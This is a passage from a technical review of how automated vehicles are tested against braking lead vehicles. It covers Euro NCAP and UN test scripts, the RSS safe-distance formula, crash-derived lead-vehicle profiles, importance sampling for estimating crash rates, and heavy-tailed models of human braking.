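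Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, uses detailed scripts of this kind to test automatic emergency braking and collision warnings in cars with human drivers. An assessor could run the same scripts in front of an automated vehicle. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes three tests with a car ahead in the same lane.

| Lead vehicle | Test car's speed | Lead vehicle's speed | Lead vehicle's motion |
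|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10 to 80 km/h | 0 | none |
| Slower | 30 to 130 km/h | 20 to 70 km/h | constant speed |
| Braking | 30 to 130 km/h | same as the test car | brakes at 4 m/s² from a headway of 1.0 s |

The stationary-vehicle test covers speeds only up to 80 km/h, which excludes the highway-speed crashes into stationary vehicles that the NTSB investigated. In the slower-vehicle test, the closing speed never exceeds 60 km/h.

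The lead vehicle is a dummy car on a moving platform. In the braking test it must reach a deceleration of 4 m/s² within one second, then stay within 0.5 km/h of the planned speed until it has slowed to 2 km/h. These tolerances let different laboratories run almost exactly the same test on different cars.

The test's difficulty depends on how late a car can react and still avoid contact. If the car can brake at 8 m/s² and the lead vehicle reaches its full braking rate at once, the car must react within 1.5 seconds at 30 km/h, 2.5 seconds at 90 km/h and 3.0 seconds at 130 km/h. This limit increases with speed because a one-second headway covers more distance and the car has longer to use its stronger brakes. If the lead vehicle also braked at 8 m/s², the limit would be one second at every speed. A car can therefore pass at 130 km/h with a reaction that would be far too slow behind a driver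 making a full emergency stop.

Euro NCAP has the manufacturer predict the result for each combination of speed and position, and the laboratory then checks a random selection, five for the braking test. The score depends on impact speed. In the protocol's worked example, a car approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h. The result is green if the car avoids contact, drops by one colour for each further 10 km/h of impact speed, and is red above 30 km/h.

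The random selection makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for one particular speed. Euro NCAP also repeats some tests with a small change, such as a different braking rate or starting position for the lead vehicle, or a human driver in place of the robot that normally steers the test car. These variations are worth 0.2 of the 2 points for the braking test. In the nominal test, the lead vehicle still brakes at 4 m/s² from one second ahead, and manufacturers know this in advance.

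The laboratory does not normally run the braking test above 100 km/h, because of the limits of the platform and the risk of damage. A manufacturer that claims good performance at those speeds has to support the claim with simulations or its own track tests. So even in a programme known for physical testing, tests with the fastest braking lead vehicles may be run only in simulation.

### The UN rules

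UN Regulation No. 157 uses harder braking. It requires an automated lane-keeping system to avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. In the track test, the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops. The automated vehicle starts from its own following distance, which in the original version of the regulation had to be a gap of at least 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, the highest speed then allowed.

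The lead vehicle brakes harder in the UN test than in Euro NCAP's (6 m/s² against 4 m/s²), but the UN test's longer headway makes up for it. At 60 km/h, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² has about two seconds to react in either test.

The regulation's pass mark also depends on the simulated careful driver described earlier. Assessors use that driver in three situations: when a lead vehicle brakes, when a vehicle cuts in, and when a vehicle moves out of the lane to reveal a slower one. In *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, Olleja (2026) tested the regulation's driver models in near-crashes recorded on American roads and found that they did not respond as competent and careful drivers would. The pass mark will be wrong if the reference driver is wrong, even if the lead vehicle brakes exactly as a real one does.

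Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep to a lane and, since a 2022 amendment, can also change lanes. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves completely. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum's officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties, the 1958 and 1998 agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. The new regulation is No. 185 under the 1958 agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

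UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the rules provide common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarises the version for the 1998 agreement, says manufacturers must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They must also write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft relied on the safety case and did not set a single performance threshold.

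A manufacturer can still include scripted braking in a safety case, but passing one script would no longer be enough. If the manufacturer relied on simulation, it would also have to justify its simulated lead vehicles, because testing has to meet strict criteria for credibility, according to CTV News.

### From a braking limit to a safe distance

A script tests one braking rate at a time. Another approach is to assume a maximum braking rate for the lead vehicle and calculate how far back the automated vehicle has to stay. The best-known example of this approach is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017.

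Here v is again the automated vehicle's speed and u the lead vehicle's. RSS makes pessimistic assumptions about both vehicles. The lead vehicle brakes at its maximum rate, b_lead, until it stops. The automated vehicle takes a response time R to react, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at no less than b_own. The minimum safe distance is

d = vR + ½aR² + (v + aR)² / (2b_own) − u² / (2b_lead)

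or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the automated vehicle covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the lead vehicle's braking distance.

If the automated vehicle doesn't accelerate during its response time, and both vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the safe distance reduces to vR. This gives the rule from the first example, that the delay must be shorter than the time headway. Suppose instead that both vehicles travel at 25 m/s and brake at 6 m/s², R is one second and a is 2 m/s². The safe distance is 34.7 metres, so the 30-metre gap in the first example would be too short. If the lead vehicle could brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance would be 47.7 metres.

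The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop. This is sufficient if b_own is no greater than b_lead, because the gap then keeps shrinking until the automated vehicle stops. If the automated vehicle has stronger brakes, it can hit the lead vehicle while both are still moving, even though their stopping points would leave a gap. An assessor who assumes stronger brakes for the automated vehicle than for the lead vehicle has to check for this separately.

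The worst case in RSS is a script in which the lead vehicle brakes at b_lead from the first moment, although RSS doesn't simulate a lead vehicle. Any other lead vehicle that starts in the same state and never brakes harder than b_lead will be at least as far along the road at every later moment. If the automated vehicle always responds as the formula assumes, testing it against this one script covers all those other lead vehicles too.

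Real driving software may not respond that way, and then the hardest braking is not necessarily the most dangerous. Suppose an automated vehicle is 25 metres behind a lead vehicle, both are travelling at 25 m/s, and the automated vehicle can brake at no more than 5 m/s². If the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², the software reacts within half a second and the automated vehicle stops with about 2 metres to spare. If the lead vehicle brakes at only 2 m/s², the software does not react until four seconds later, when the time to collision is close to one second, and the automated vehicle hits the lead vehicle.

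IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model should make about other road users, including how hard a lead vehicle may brake, but leaves the values to the developer. One developer can assume a limit of 6 m/s² and another 8 m/s², and both can follow the standard. A claim that a vehicle meets IEEE 2846 or RSS is therefore hard to interpret without the assumed values.

A developer could take the limit from physics. On a level road, a vehicle that relies on its tyres cannot brake much harder than the road's friction coefficient multiplied by 9.8 m/s². A coefficient of 0.72 gives 7.06 m/s², and the minimum of 0.9 that Euro NCAP requires of its test tracks gives 8.8 m/s². A limit of 6 m/s² is therefore a judgement about what drivers are likely to do, and some lead vehicles will exceed it. The formula is still correct in those cases, but it no longer guarantees that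 the automated vehicle will avoid a collision.

### Passing with a nine-second headway

In 2026, researchers at the University of Michigan's Mcity test facility used scripted lead vehicles to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation tests of 14 driving skills, including following a lead vehicle.

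Each run began with both vehicles stationary. The lead vehicle accelerated to a set speed, held it until the distance between the vehicles settled, then braked to a stop. The researchers ran each of 40 combinations of acceleration, speed and braking three times, with braking rates from 0.3 to 7.0 m/s². They excluded cases they considered trivial and cases that would need more braking than the tyres could provide. A collision in any run would have meant failure.

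Autoware passed all 120 runs, but it followed far behind the lead vehicle. Its shortest headway while cruising ranged from 5.54 to 9.40 seconds, with a median of 8.51. Liu and colleagues consider 0.9 to 2.2 seconds normal and call anything above 3.0 ultra-conservative.

At such distances, the lead vehicle's braking rate makes little difference. Autoware typically began to brake 41 metres away and stopped about 7.5 metres short. Stopping from its free-driving speed of 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) in the available distance requires a deceleration of only about 1 m/s². A lead vehicle braking at 7 m/s² from the same speed would stop in 1.2 seconds, but the automated vehicle would still have plenty of room. With a headway of 5.5 seconds, software that waited five seconds and then braked as hard as the lead vehicle would also have passed the test.

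The pass does show that the software can follow a vehicle, stop behind it and start again without hitting it. If the software always keeps such a long distance, it will also be safe from nearly anything the lead vehicle does. This is a legitimate way to avoid a crash, and a test that forced the software to follow more closely would not represent how it drives.

But in city traffic, a 40-metre gap encourages other drivers to cut in, and the software then has a new lead vehicle at a distance set by the other driver. The cut-in test gives some idea of how the software would respond. Autoware passed that test too, with no collisions in 108 runs, but its average braking was always between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s², although the braking needed ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². The averages may hide short peaks of harder braking, since even the most demanding run ended without a collision. Still, they suggest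 that the software doesn't brake much harder when the danger is greater. The car-following test could not have revealed this weakness, because none of its runs required hard braking.

Even with a perfect score in 120 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence, if the runs were independent random samples of lead-vehicle behaviour. But the repeats are not independent, because they use the same script. Counting only the 40 different cases raises that limit to 7%. The test also left out perception, since the researchers gave the software the exact positions of other vehicles.

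*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the test to a driving-licence test, which checks basic skills in known situations, and does not present it as proof of overall safety. Basic skills are worth checking because, according to a study the paper cites, more than 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Autoware failed eight of the other 13 skills, and in a separate simulation of whole traffic it crashed about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

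Euro NCAP avoids the problem of long headways by placing the lead vehicle one second ahead, whatever distance the car would normally keep. This tests emergency braking, but not whether the car would follow that closely on its own. To test both, an assessor needs to run the script twice, first from the distance the software sets and then from a short gap, such as one left by a vehicle that has just cut in.

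### What lead vehicles did before real crashes

The scripts described so far assume that a lead vehicle brakes at a constant rate. Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) found no evidence for this assumption in the literature, so they tested it in *Modeling Lead-Vehicle Kinematics for Rear-End Crash Scenario Generation* using recordings from rear-ended vehicles.

The data came from two American collections. The first is a national sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Its speeds came from the event data recorder in the struck car. The second followed more than 3,300 instrumented cars in everyday driving between 2010 and 2013, so it includes minor crashes and near-crashes as well as serious ones. Together they provided 132 usable crashes, each with up to five seconds of the lead vehicle's speed before the impact.

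That is a small number for a statistical model, so the researchers added 82 near-crashes in which the lead vehicle moved much as it had in one of the crashes. They reasoned that many of these would have been crashes if the following driver had reacted a little later. Each near-crash shares the statistical weight of the crash it resembles, so the additions add variety without giving any type of crash more weight.

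Including every near-crash would have made lead vehicles appear to brake harder than they do. The software that searched the recordings for rear-end near-crashes looked mainly for braking of at least 0.65 g (6.4 m/s²), so it missed many in which the lead vehicle slowed gently.

Wu and colleagues then approximated each speed recording with straight lines, each representing a period of constant acceleration. They allowed up to three breakpoints, where the acceleration changes, and gave more weight to the moments just before the impact. They added a breakpoint only if it raised R², the share of the variation in speed that the lines explain, by a minimum amount that depended on how much the speed changed. The minimum was 0.012 for a vehicle that slowed from 20 to 10 m/s, but 0.06 for one that slowed only from 20 to 18 m/s, because a following driver would hardly notice such a small change.

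The lines fitted well, with an adjusted R² above 0.9 in 98.3% of events. The researchers then described each event with six numbers: the speed at impact, up to two rates of acceleration, how long each of those lasted, and how long the vehicle had held a steady speed at the end. The events fell into these patterns:

| Lead vehicle in the last five seconds | Share |
|---|---|
| Stationary throughout | 25.5% |
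| One constant rate of acceleration or braking | 10.5% |
| One constant rate, then a steady speed | 10.2% |
| Acceleration falls, e.g. speeds up and then brakes hard | 33.5% |
| Acceleration rises but the vehicle is still slowing, e.g. brakes hard and then gently | 15.7% |
| Acceleration rises and the vehicle is speeding up by the end | 4.6% |

Wu and colleagues class the first three rows, which total 46.2% of events, as constant acceleration. More than half of the lead vehicles in these rows were stationary. In the other 53.8% of events, the lead vehicle's acceleration changed at least once.

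This is strong evidence against assuming a single rate for the whole five seconds, as many crash reconstructions do. It is weaker evidence against Euro NCAP's script, in which the lead vehicle holds its speed and then brakes. A real driver who did the same would be changing rate and could fall into the 33.5% group, so the percentages don't measure how often the script would be a good description.

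Recorded crashes show lead-vehicle behaviour that is missing from the standard scripts, in which the lead vehicle brakes steadily to a standstill. A lead vehicle that speeds up before braking may cause the automated vehicle to accelerate just before it has to stop. A lead vehicle that brakes hard and then eases off may still be moving when the automated vehicle reaches it, and an automated vehicle that expects it to pull away could release its brakes too early.

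The drivers of the lead vehicles that had been stationary for five seconds did nothing sudden, so in most of these crashes the following driver probably noticed too late or not at all. Putting the same stationary vehicle in front of an automated vehicle mainly tests whether the sensors detect it. If the simulation gives the software perfect information, as Mcity's did, this quarter of the cases becomes very easy.

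The shares also depend on what counts as a crash. Wu and colleagues kept the proportion of severe and minor crashes from the everyday-driving study, so minor crashes carry about 82% of the weight. An assessor concerned mainly with serious injuries would have to recalculate the shares for severe crashes alone, using far fewer events.

### Ten thousand synthetic lead vehicles

To create new lead vehicles, Wu and colleagues divided the events into seven groups, largely following the patterns in the table. One group contains the stationary vehicles, which need no model. For each of the others, they worked out how the six numbers are distributed and how they are correlated. If vehicles in a group that brake harder also brake for a shorter time, for example, the model has to preserve this, or it will produce long, hard stops unlike any in the recorded events.

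They then drew random values from these distributions and discarded impossible results, such as a vehicle reversing or braking harder than 1 g. They assembled 10,000 speed profiles from the remaining results, keeping each group in its original proportion.

In statistical tests, the synthetic vehicles did not differ significantly from the real ones on any of the six numbers. The results also did not change significantly when the researchers repeated the modelling with a random 10% or 20% of the events left out.

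These checks compare the synthetic profiles with the same events that the researchers used to build the model, so they show that the model reproduces its own data, but not that it would match new crashes. The main test also examines one variable at a time, so it could miss an unrealistic combination of speed, braking and duration. With so few events, a test may also miss a real difference. The vehicles that were speeding up at the end make up only 4.6% of the total, or about ten events if all counted equally.

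According to the abstract, crashes generated with the model accurately match crash data, but the study simulated no crashes. It generated only the lead vehicle's motion and left the following vehicle to later work. To use the profiles, an assessor has to supply the starting gap and the automated vehicle's speed from another source. The assessor should not sample the gap independently of the braking because, as noted earlier, dense traffic affects both.

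The straight lines also make the acceleration change instantly, while a real driver takes a moment to press the pedal. An automated vehicle that detects sudden changes might react sooner to the synthetic vehicle than to a real one. Wu and colleagues suggest smoothing the transitions in future versions.

The synthetic lead vehicle also cannot respond to the vehicle behind it. Wu and colleagues consider the lead vehicle's behaviour mostly independent of the follower's, which is reasonable over five seconds of ordinary following. This would be less reasonable if the lead driver saw the follower approaching too fast and moved forward to make room.

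A more basic limitation is that every profile comes from a crash or near-crash in which a human was following. The profiles are well suited to testing whether an automated vehicle would have avoided the crashes that people have. They leave out lead-vehicle behaviour that human drivers handle easily but an automated vehicle might not. For example, if some software misread a car that crept forward at a junction and stopped again, few human crashes would reveal the fault.

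Using ordinary driving instead would introduce other errors. Olleja compared crashes generated from everyday driving and near-crashes with real ones, and found that the generated crashes could be substantially less severe and give inaccurate estimates of a safety system's benefit. Recorded crashes are therefore worth including when estimating how many injuries a system would prevent, even if there are only 132 of them.

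### Repeatability without constant braking

Scripts remain useful because the lead vehicle does the same thing every time. If a developer changes the software and reruns the same script, any difference in the result comes from the software or from the rest of the simulation. At Mcity, the final distance behind the lead vehicle varied by 33 centimetres across 120 runs, so a new version of Autoware that stopped 5 metres behind would stand out immediately. If the lead vehicle behaved randomly, the developer might need hundreds of runs to notice the change.

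A script also allows a clear pass mark that people outside the company can check. The same script can run on a track and in a simulator, so the track results can be used to check the simulator. Euro NCAP does this by comparing a manufacturer's simulated predictions with physical tests. This check would be much harder to arrange if the lead vehicle's motion depended on a whole street of simulated traffic.

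These advantages don't require braking at a constant rate. An assessor could choose a hundred of Wu and colleagues' profiles, publish them and use the same hundred for every vehicle. The test would be just as repeatable, and would include lead vehicles that speed up before they brake or ease off the brake before they stop.

Setting the pass mark would take more work, because some combinations of profile and starting gap make a collision unavoidable. The assessor could use the RSS formula to set a safe starting distance for each profile, but the result would depend on the assumed braking limit. Alternatively, the assessor could exclude cases in which a good reference driver could not avoid a collision, but this would require a better reference driver than the ones in Regulation No. 157.

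Even a realistic script does not specify how often its braking pattern occurs in traffic. Wu and colleagues' weights indicate how common each pattern is among crashes, not how often a driver meets it per kilometre. If an automated vehicle fails three of the hundred profiles, we therefore learn three of its weaknesses but cannot work out its crash rate.

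## Random acceleration: estimating crash rates from ordinary driving

To estimate a crash rate, an assessor needs lead vehicles that brake hard as often as real ones do. One approach is to choose the lead vehicle's motion at random, with probabilities taken from ordinary driving, and count the crashes over a very large number of runs. Zhao and colleagues built their random surrogate for this purpose and found a way to reduce the number of runs from hundreds of millions to a few thousand.

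### A lead vehicle that runs on noise

Their data came from cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, 98 of which had a camera system that measured the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. So the recordings describe lead vehicles directly, unlike most calibration data, which describe followers. Zhao and colleagues extracted 163,332 stretches of following and fitted one equation to all of them:

next a = h₀ + h₁ · a + h₂ · u + ε

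Here a is the lead vehicle's acceleration, u is its speed and ε is a normally distributed random term. For a time step of 0.3 seconds, the fitted values are h₀ = 0.034, h₁ = 0.8516 and h₂ = −0.0014, and ε has a standard deviation of 0.395 m/s².

With this value of h₁, 85% of the present acceleration carries over to the next step, so a burst of braking fades by half in about 1.3 seconds. The speed term pulls the vehicle towards 24 m/s, where h₀ and h₂u cancel out. At 20 m/s, this pull adds only 0.04 m/s² to the acceleration, and the remainder is random.

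Two steps in the fitting make the modeled lead vehicle drive more smoothly than real ones. Zhao and colleagues averaged the measured acceleration over 1.6 seconds to reduce noise, which also flattens short bursts of hard braking. They also used a regression method that gives outliers less weight, which sensibly reduces the influence of sensor errors but also reduces that of emergency stops.

The averaging may also account for some of the persistence in h₁. Even if the measured acceleration were pure noise, averaging it over 1.6 seconds would produce a correlation of 0.81 between values 0.3 seconds apart.

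Zhao and colleagues placed a simulated automated vehicle behind this lead vehicle and gave it a simple controller that aims for a two-second headway. Both vehicles start at 20 m/s, and a run lasts up to 119 steps, or about 36 seconds. The lead vehicle's speed must stay between 1 and 50 m/s, so it never stops completely.

### How importance sampling works

Nearly every run of this simulation ends without a crash. Importance sampling changes the probabilities so that crashes become common, then corrects the result for that change.

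Suppose, for example, that each run draws a single number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the vehicles crash if the number exceeds 4. This happens in about one run in 32,000. If the assessor instead draws from a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same standard deviation, half the runs crash. Each crash then gets a weight equal to the number's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. A draw of exactly 4 gets a weight of 0.00034, and a draw of 5 gets 0.000006. Adding up the weights and dividing by the total number of runs gives an estimate of the original probability, one in 32,000.

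To get within 20% of the true value with 80% confidence, the assessor would need 1.3 million ordinary runs but only about 185 shifted ones.

Car-following is harder because the lead vehicle draws a new random number at every step, and the numbers have to work together to cause a crash. In the group's earlier work on lane changes, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), the random draws took place only once, at the start of the manoeuvre. That method replaced 47 million miles of simulated driving with about 4,000. For car-following, Zhao and colleagues used this procedure:

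1. Pick a time for the crash at random, from the earliest physically possible moment to the end of the run.
2. Calculate the most probable sequence of random terms that would close the gap at that time. With normal noise, this is the sequence that needs the smallest total of squared departures from the average.
3. Shift the average of ε at each step to match that sequence, but keep its standard deviation, so that every run still differs.
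4. Simulate the run and note whether the vehicles crash.
5. Weight the run by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the lead vehicle's whole motion under the original equation divided by its density under the shifted one. Because the crash time is random, the second density is an average over all the possible times.

The estimated crash probability is then

(1/n) · Σ (1 if run i crashed, otherwise 0) · (weight of run i)

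### A saving of 100,000 times

Zhao and colleagues estimated the probability of three kinds of event, each to within 20% at 80% confidence. They counted moderate or worse injuries by applying a published formula for injury risk to the impact speed.

| Event | Ordinary runs | Accelerated runs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 times |
| Injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 times |
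| Conflict (gap under 30 feet, or 9 m) | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 times |

The accelerated method needed roughly the same number of runs in each row, so the saving depends mainly on how rare the event is. A tighter estimate, within 10% at 95% confidence, would take about nine times as many runs, which is only about 36,000 for crashes.

For comparison, they tried a cruder method that replaced the normal noise with uniform noise between −3 and +3 standard deviations. The estimated crash rate had not settled after a million runs. The wider noise made the lead vehicle's acceleration vary more, but successive increases and decreases tended to cancel out, so the vehicle remained easy to follow. This method also never draws a value beyond three standard deviations, whereas normal noise does so at least once in about 27% of full-length runs. Its estimate would therefore have been too low even with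 unlimited runs.

In a typical crash in the accelerated runs, the lead vehicle sped up and opened the gap, the automated vehicle accelerated to catch up and overshot, and the lead vehicle then braked. Zhao and colleagues point out that the Euro NCAP tests of the time contained nothing similar. Real lead vehicles also varied their braking in the crashes and near-crashes that Wu and colleagues studied, for example by braking hard and then gently. Finding a weakness such as the automated vehicle's overshoot is useful even if its estimated frequency is wrong.

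The search for the most probable crash requires knowing how the automated vehicle responds. That was easy here because the controller is a short linear formula, but real driving software is far more complicated. An assessor could plan the shifts with a simplified version of the software and then run the tests on the real software. The weights would still be correct, but the runs might miss some of the ways the real software fails.

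Suppose the vehicles in the one-number example also crash when the number is below −4. This doubles the true crash probability, but a distribution centred on 4 almost never produces such a number. The estimate would therefore settle at half the correct value, and the error would not be detectable from the results.

### Unbiased relative to the lead-vehicle model

Zhao and colleagues found that the accelerated estimates approached those from ordinary simulation, and concluded that this "demonstrates that the Accelerated Evaluation is unbiased." The ordinary simulations use the same lead-vehicle equation without the shifts, so the comparison shows that importance sampling recovers the crash rate behind this simulated lead vehicle. Whether that rate matches the crash rate behind real vehicles also depends on how well the equation describes hard braking, which the comparison does not test.

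The fitted values allow a check. Ignoring the weak effect of speed, the standard deviation of the lead vehicle's acceleration is

0.395 / √(1 − 0.8516²) = 0.75 m/s²

Braking at 6 m/s² is therefore about eight standard deviations from the average. Under a normal distribution, a lead vehicle brakes this hard in roughly one 0.3-second time step in 1.2 quadrillion, or once in 11 million years of continuous driving. At 20 m/s, that is about 4.5 trillion miles. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so if every vehicle in the country followed this equation, one of them would brake this hard, for a single time step, about every 16 months.

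The simulated automated vehicle crashes much more often than the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s². Ordinary simulation needs about 41 crashes to reach the stated precision, so 430 million runs imply about one crash per 10 million runs. The chance that the lead vehicle's braking reaches 6 m/s² at any point during a run is at most about one in 10 trillion, so after weighting, no more than about one crash in a million can involve braking that hard. Nearly all of the estimated crash rate therefore comes from gentler braking combined with the controller's tendency to overshoot.

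An emergency stop like the one in Regulation No. 157's track test therefore contributes almost nothing to this crash rate. The rate could be too low, because real lead drivers sometimes brake much harder than the equation allows. It could also be too high, because real drivers may be less likely to produce the long, unlucky sequences of moderate acceleration and braking that cause the simulated crashes.

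The estimate is also very sensitive to the amount of noise. Because the lead vehicle and the controller are both linear, the gap has a normal distribution too, and a one-in-10-million crash is roughly a 5.2-standard-deviation event. If the true standard deviation of the noise were 10% larger than the fitted value, crashes would be about 11 times as frequent. Averaging the data over 1.6 seconds could easily cause an error of that size. The 20% margin in the results accounts only for the limited number of runs, so it greatly understates the real uncertainty.

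### How often people brake hard

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Characteristics of Driver Acceleration Behavior and Its Probability Model*, measured braking in everyday driving. They gave instrumented Volvos to 32 drivers in the Shanghai area for three months each and recorded 121,951 kilometres. Of the 17 distributions they tried, a Pareto distribution fitted best. A Pareto tail falls off more slowly than an exponential one, and far more slowly than a normal one, which fitted badly. Their fitted parameters give the probability that a driver who is braking is doing so harder than x:

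P = (1 + 0.0894x / 0.4544)^(−1/0.0894)

The table compares this with the normal distribution implied by Zhao and colleagues' equation, and with an exponential distribution that has the same average as the Pareto.

| Braking harder than | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1 in 5 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 7 |
| 2 m/s² | 1 in 130 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 41 |
| 3 m/s² | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 410 | 1 in 180 |
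| 6 m/s² | 1 in 600 trillion | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 6,100 |

All three distributions agree fairly well on gentle braking, which makes up most driving, but at 6 m/s² the figure from the Pareto distribution is about 100 billion times the figure from the normal distribution.

The comparison isn't exact because the Shanghai data cover all driving, including stops at traffic lights, while Zhao and colleagues used only steady following. Liu and colleagues also found that braking is hardest at 5 to 10 m/s and gentler at higher speeds.

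The Pareto curve probably exaggerates the hardest braking as well. If the Volvos were slowing down for a third of their 3,432 hours of driving, the curve implies about 11 minutes of braking at more than 6 m/s². At one second per stop, that would be about 20 emergency stops per driver in three months, which seems far too many. But even if the curve is a thousand times too high for braking this hard, the normal distribution is still too low by a factor of 100 million.

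The normal distribution fits much better at 3 m/s². In *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following*, Laughter (2026) found 492 episodes of sustained braking in 29 hours of American car-following data from the NGSIM collection. About 24 of them (4.9%) exceeded 3 m/s², though some of these may be errors, given the faults in the NGSIM recordings. Zhao and colleagues' equation would produce about four seconds of such braking in 29 hours, perhaps half a dozen short episodes. The equation therefore describes everyday slowing reasonably well and is badly inaccurate only in emergencies.

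German motorway data provide even less information about hard braking. *Highway traffic data* (2019) examined 3,323 cases of close following in highD, a collection of drone recordings. At the most critical moment, 41.7% of the following vehicles were slowing down, but only 2.4% were actively braking. That is about 80 vehicles, few of which were likely making emergency stops.

The heavier tail may come from how people use the pedals. According to *Empirical basis for car-following theory development*, drivers change their acceleration in separate decisions, on average every 2.5 seconds, rather than continuously, and the sizes of these changes are not normally distributed. *How human drivers control their vehicle* also describes control in discrete, noisy steps. Zhao and colleagues' lead vehicle would receive about eight small random pushes between two such decisions. It would brake hard only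 if many of them pointed the same way, whereas a real driver can brake hard after a single decision.

### Why the shape of the tail matters

The obvious remedy is to replace the normal noise with a heavier-tailed distribution. This would change both how often crashes occur and what a typical crash looks like.

*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) analyses a more general problem, the probability that a sum of many independent random inputs exceeds a high threshold. If the inputs have light tails, like the normal distribution, the sum usually exceeds the threshold because every input is somewhat larger than average. If the tails are heavy, it usually does so because a single input is extremely large.

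This difference determines how much data an assessor needs. If the tails are light, cutting off the extreme values of each input changes the estimated probability little, so it hardly matters that the data contain none. If they are heavy, a single large value normally causes the event, and cutting the tails off too low removes that value and reduces the estimate almost to zero.

In Zhao and colleagues' linear simulation, the gap is a weighted sum of the random terms, so the analysis applies fairly directly. Their accelerate-then-brake crashes are the light-tailed kind, in which many modest random terms add up. If the noise had a heavy tail, the typical crash would begin with sudden, hard braking, and the automated vehicle would need a quick reaction more than a well-damped controller. A developer who used the light-tailed simulation to choose between two designs could therefore pick the wrong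 one.

### Different drivers, different amounts of noise

Differences between drivers can produce a heavy tail even if each driver's acceleration is normally distributed. Zhao and colleagues fitted one equation to everyone, so all their modelled lead drivers are equally erratic. Suppose instead that nine drivers in ten have an acceleration standard deviation of 0.69 m/s² and the tenth has 1.2 m/s². The overall standard deviation is still 0.75 m/s², but braking at 6 m/s² is a five-standard-deviation event for the erratic driver and becomes about 35 million times as common across all drivers.

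Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, estimated individual differences of this kind. They fitted the IDM to 20 drivers from highD, ten in cars and ten in trucks. In their hierarchical version, each driver has separate parameters drawn from a shared distribution. When one driver's recording is short, the fit relies more on data from the other drivers, which prevents extreme estimates. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one.

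When Zhang and Sun used the same parameters for every car driver, the unexplained part of the acceleration had a standard deviation of 0.39 m/s². With individual parameters, the typical value fell to 0.20 m/s². Differences between drivers therefore accounted for about half of the apparent randomness. An assessor can also simulate new drivers by drawing from the shared distribution, but a distribution estimated from 20 people will contain few very erratic drivers.

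The noise alone is too small to make an IDM lead vehicle brake hard, so such a model still needs a front car. How often the lead vehicle makes an emergency stop therefore depends on how often the front car forces it to.

### Noise with a memory

Zhang and Sun also allowed the noise to persist. Drivers who are braking a little harder than the IDM predicts usually continue to do so for a while, and, as *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* also explains, treating these errors as independent gives biased parameters. In their memory-augmented IDM, the correlation between the noise at two moments t seconds apart is

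exp( −t² / (2ℓ²) )

They estimated ℓ at about 1.5 seconds, which gives a correlation of 0.61 after 1.5 seconds and 0.14 after three.

Persistence matters because independent errors cancel out. Leaving aside the IDM's own corrections, independent noise of 0.2 m/s², drawn five times a second, typically changes a vehicle's speed by 0.3 m/s over ten seconds. With the memory, noise of the same size changes it by about 1.15 m/s, so an automated vehicle behind has to handle four times as much variation in speed.

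Zhang and Sun conclude that the past five seconds of driving help predict what a driver does next. The evidence for the exact figure is weak, because they cut the recordings into four-second segments to save computing time and treated each one as independent. A four-second segment is too short to show a correlation between moments five seconds apart, so the figure comes from the assumed shape of the correlation curve.

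Other models produce persistence in different ways. *On the role of speed adaptation and spacing indifference in traffic instability* (2016) uses noise that is constantly pulled back towards its average. In discrete time steps, this works like Zhao and colleagues' equation without the speed term. *Langevin method for a continuous stochastic car-following model and its stability conditions* (Ngoduy, 2019) uses a random process that cannot make speeds negative, so a simulated vehicle can slow to a halt without an artificial lower limit on its speed.

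Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Context Is Not Enough*, let both the size of the noise and the length of its memory vary with the driving situation. A neural network reads the recent gaps and speeds and predicts the average acceleration and the two noise settings. On highD data, the model had lower simulation errors than models with fixed noise settings. The typical memory was 0.76 seconds, about half of Zhang and Sun's figure, probably because the network already uses recent driving as input.

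The noise in this model is still normally distributed in any given situation. Its size varies between situations, which gives the overall distribution a heavier tail, for the same reason that a mixture of drivers does. But the network can learn how large the noise should be in an emergency only from recorded emergencies, and highD has very few.

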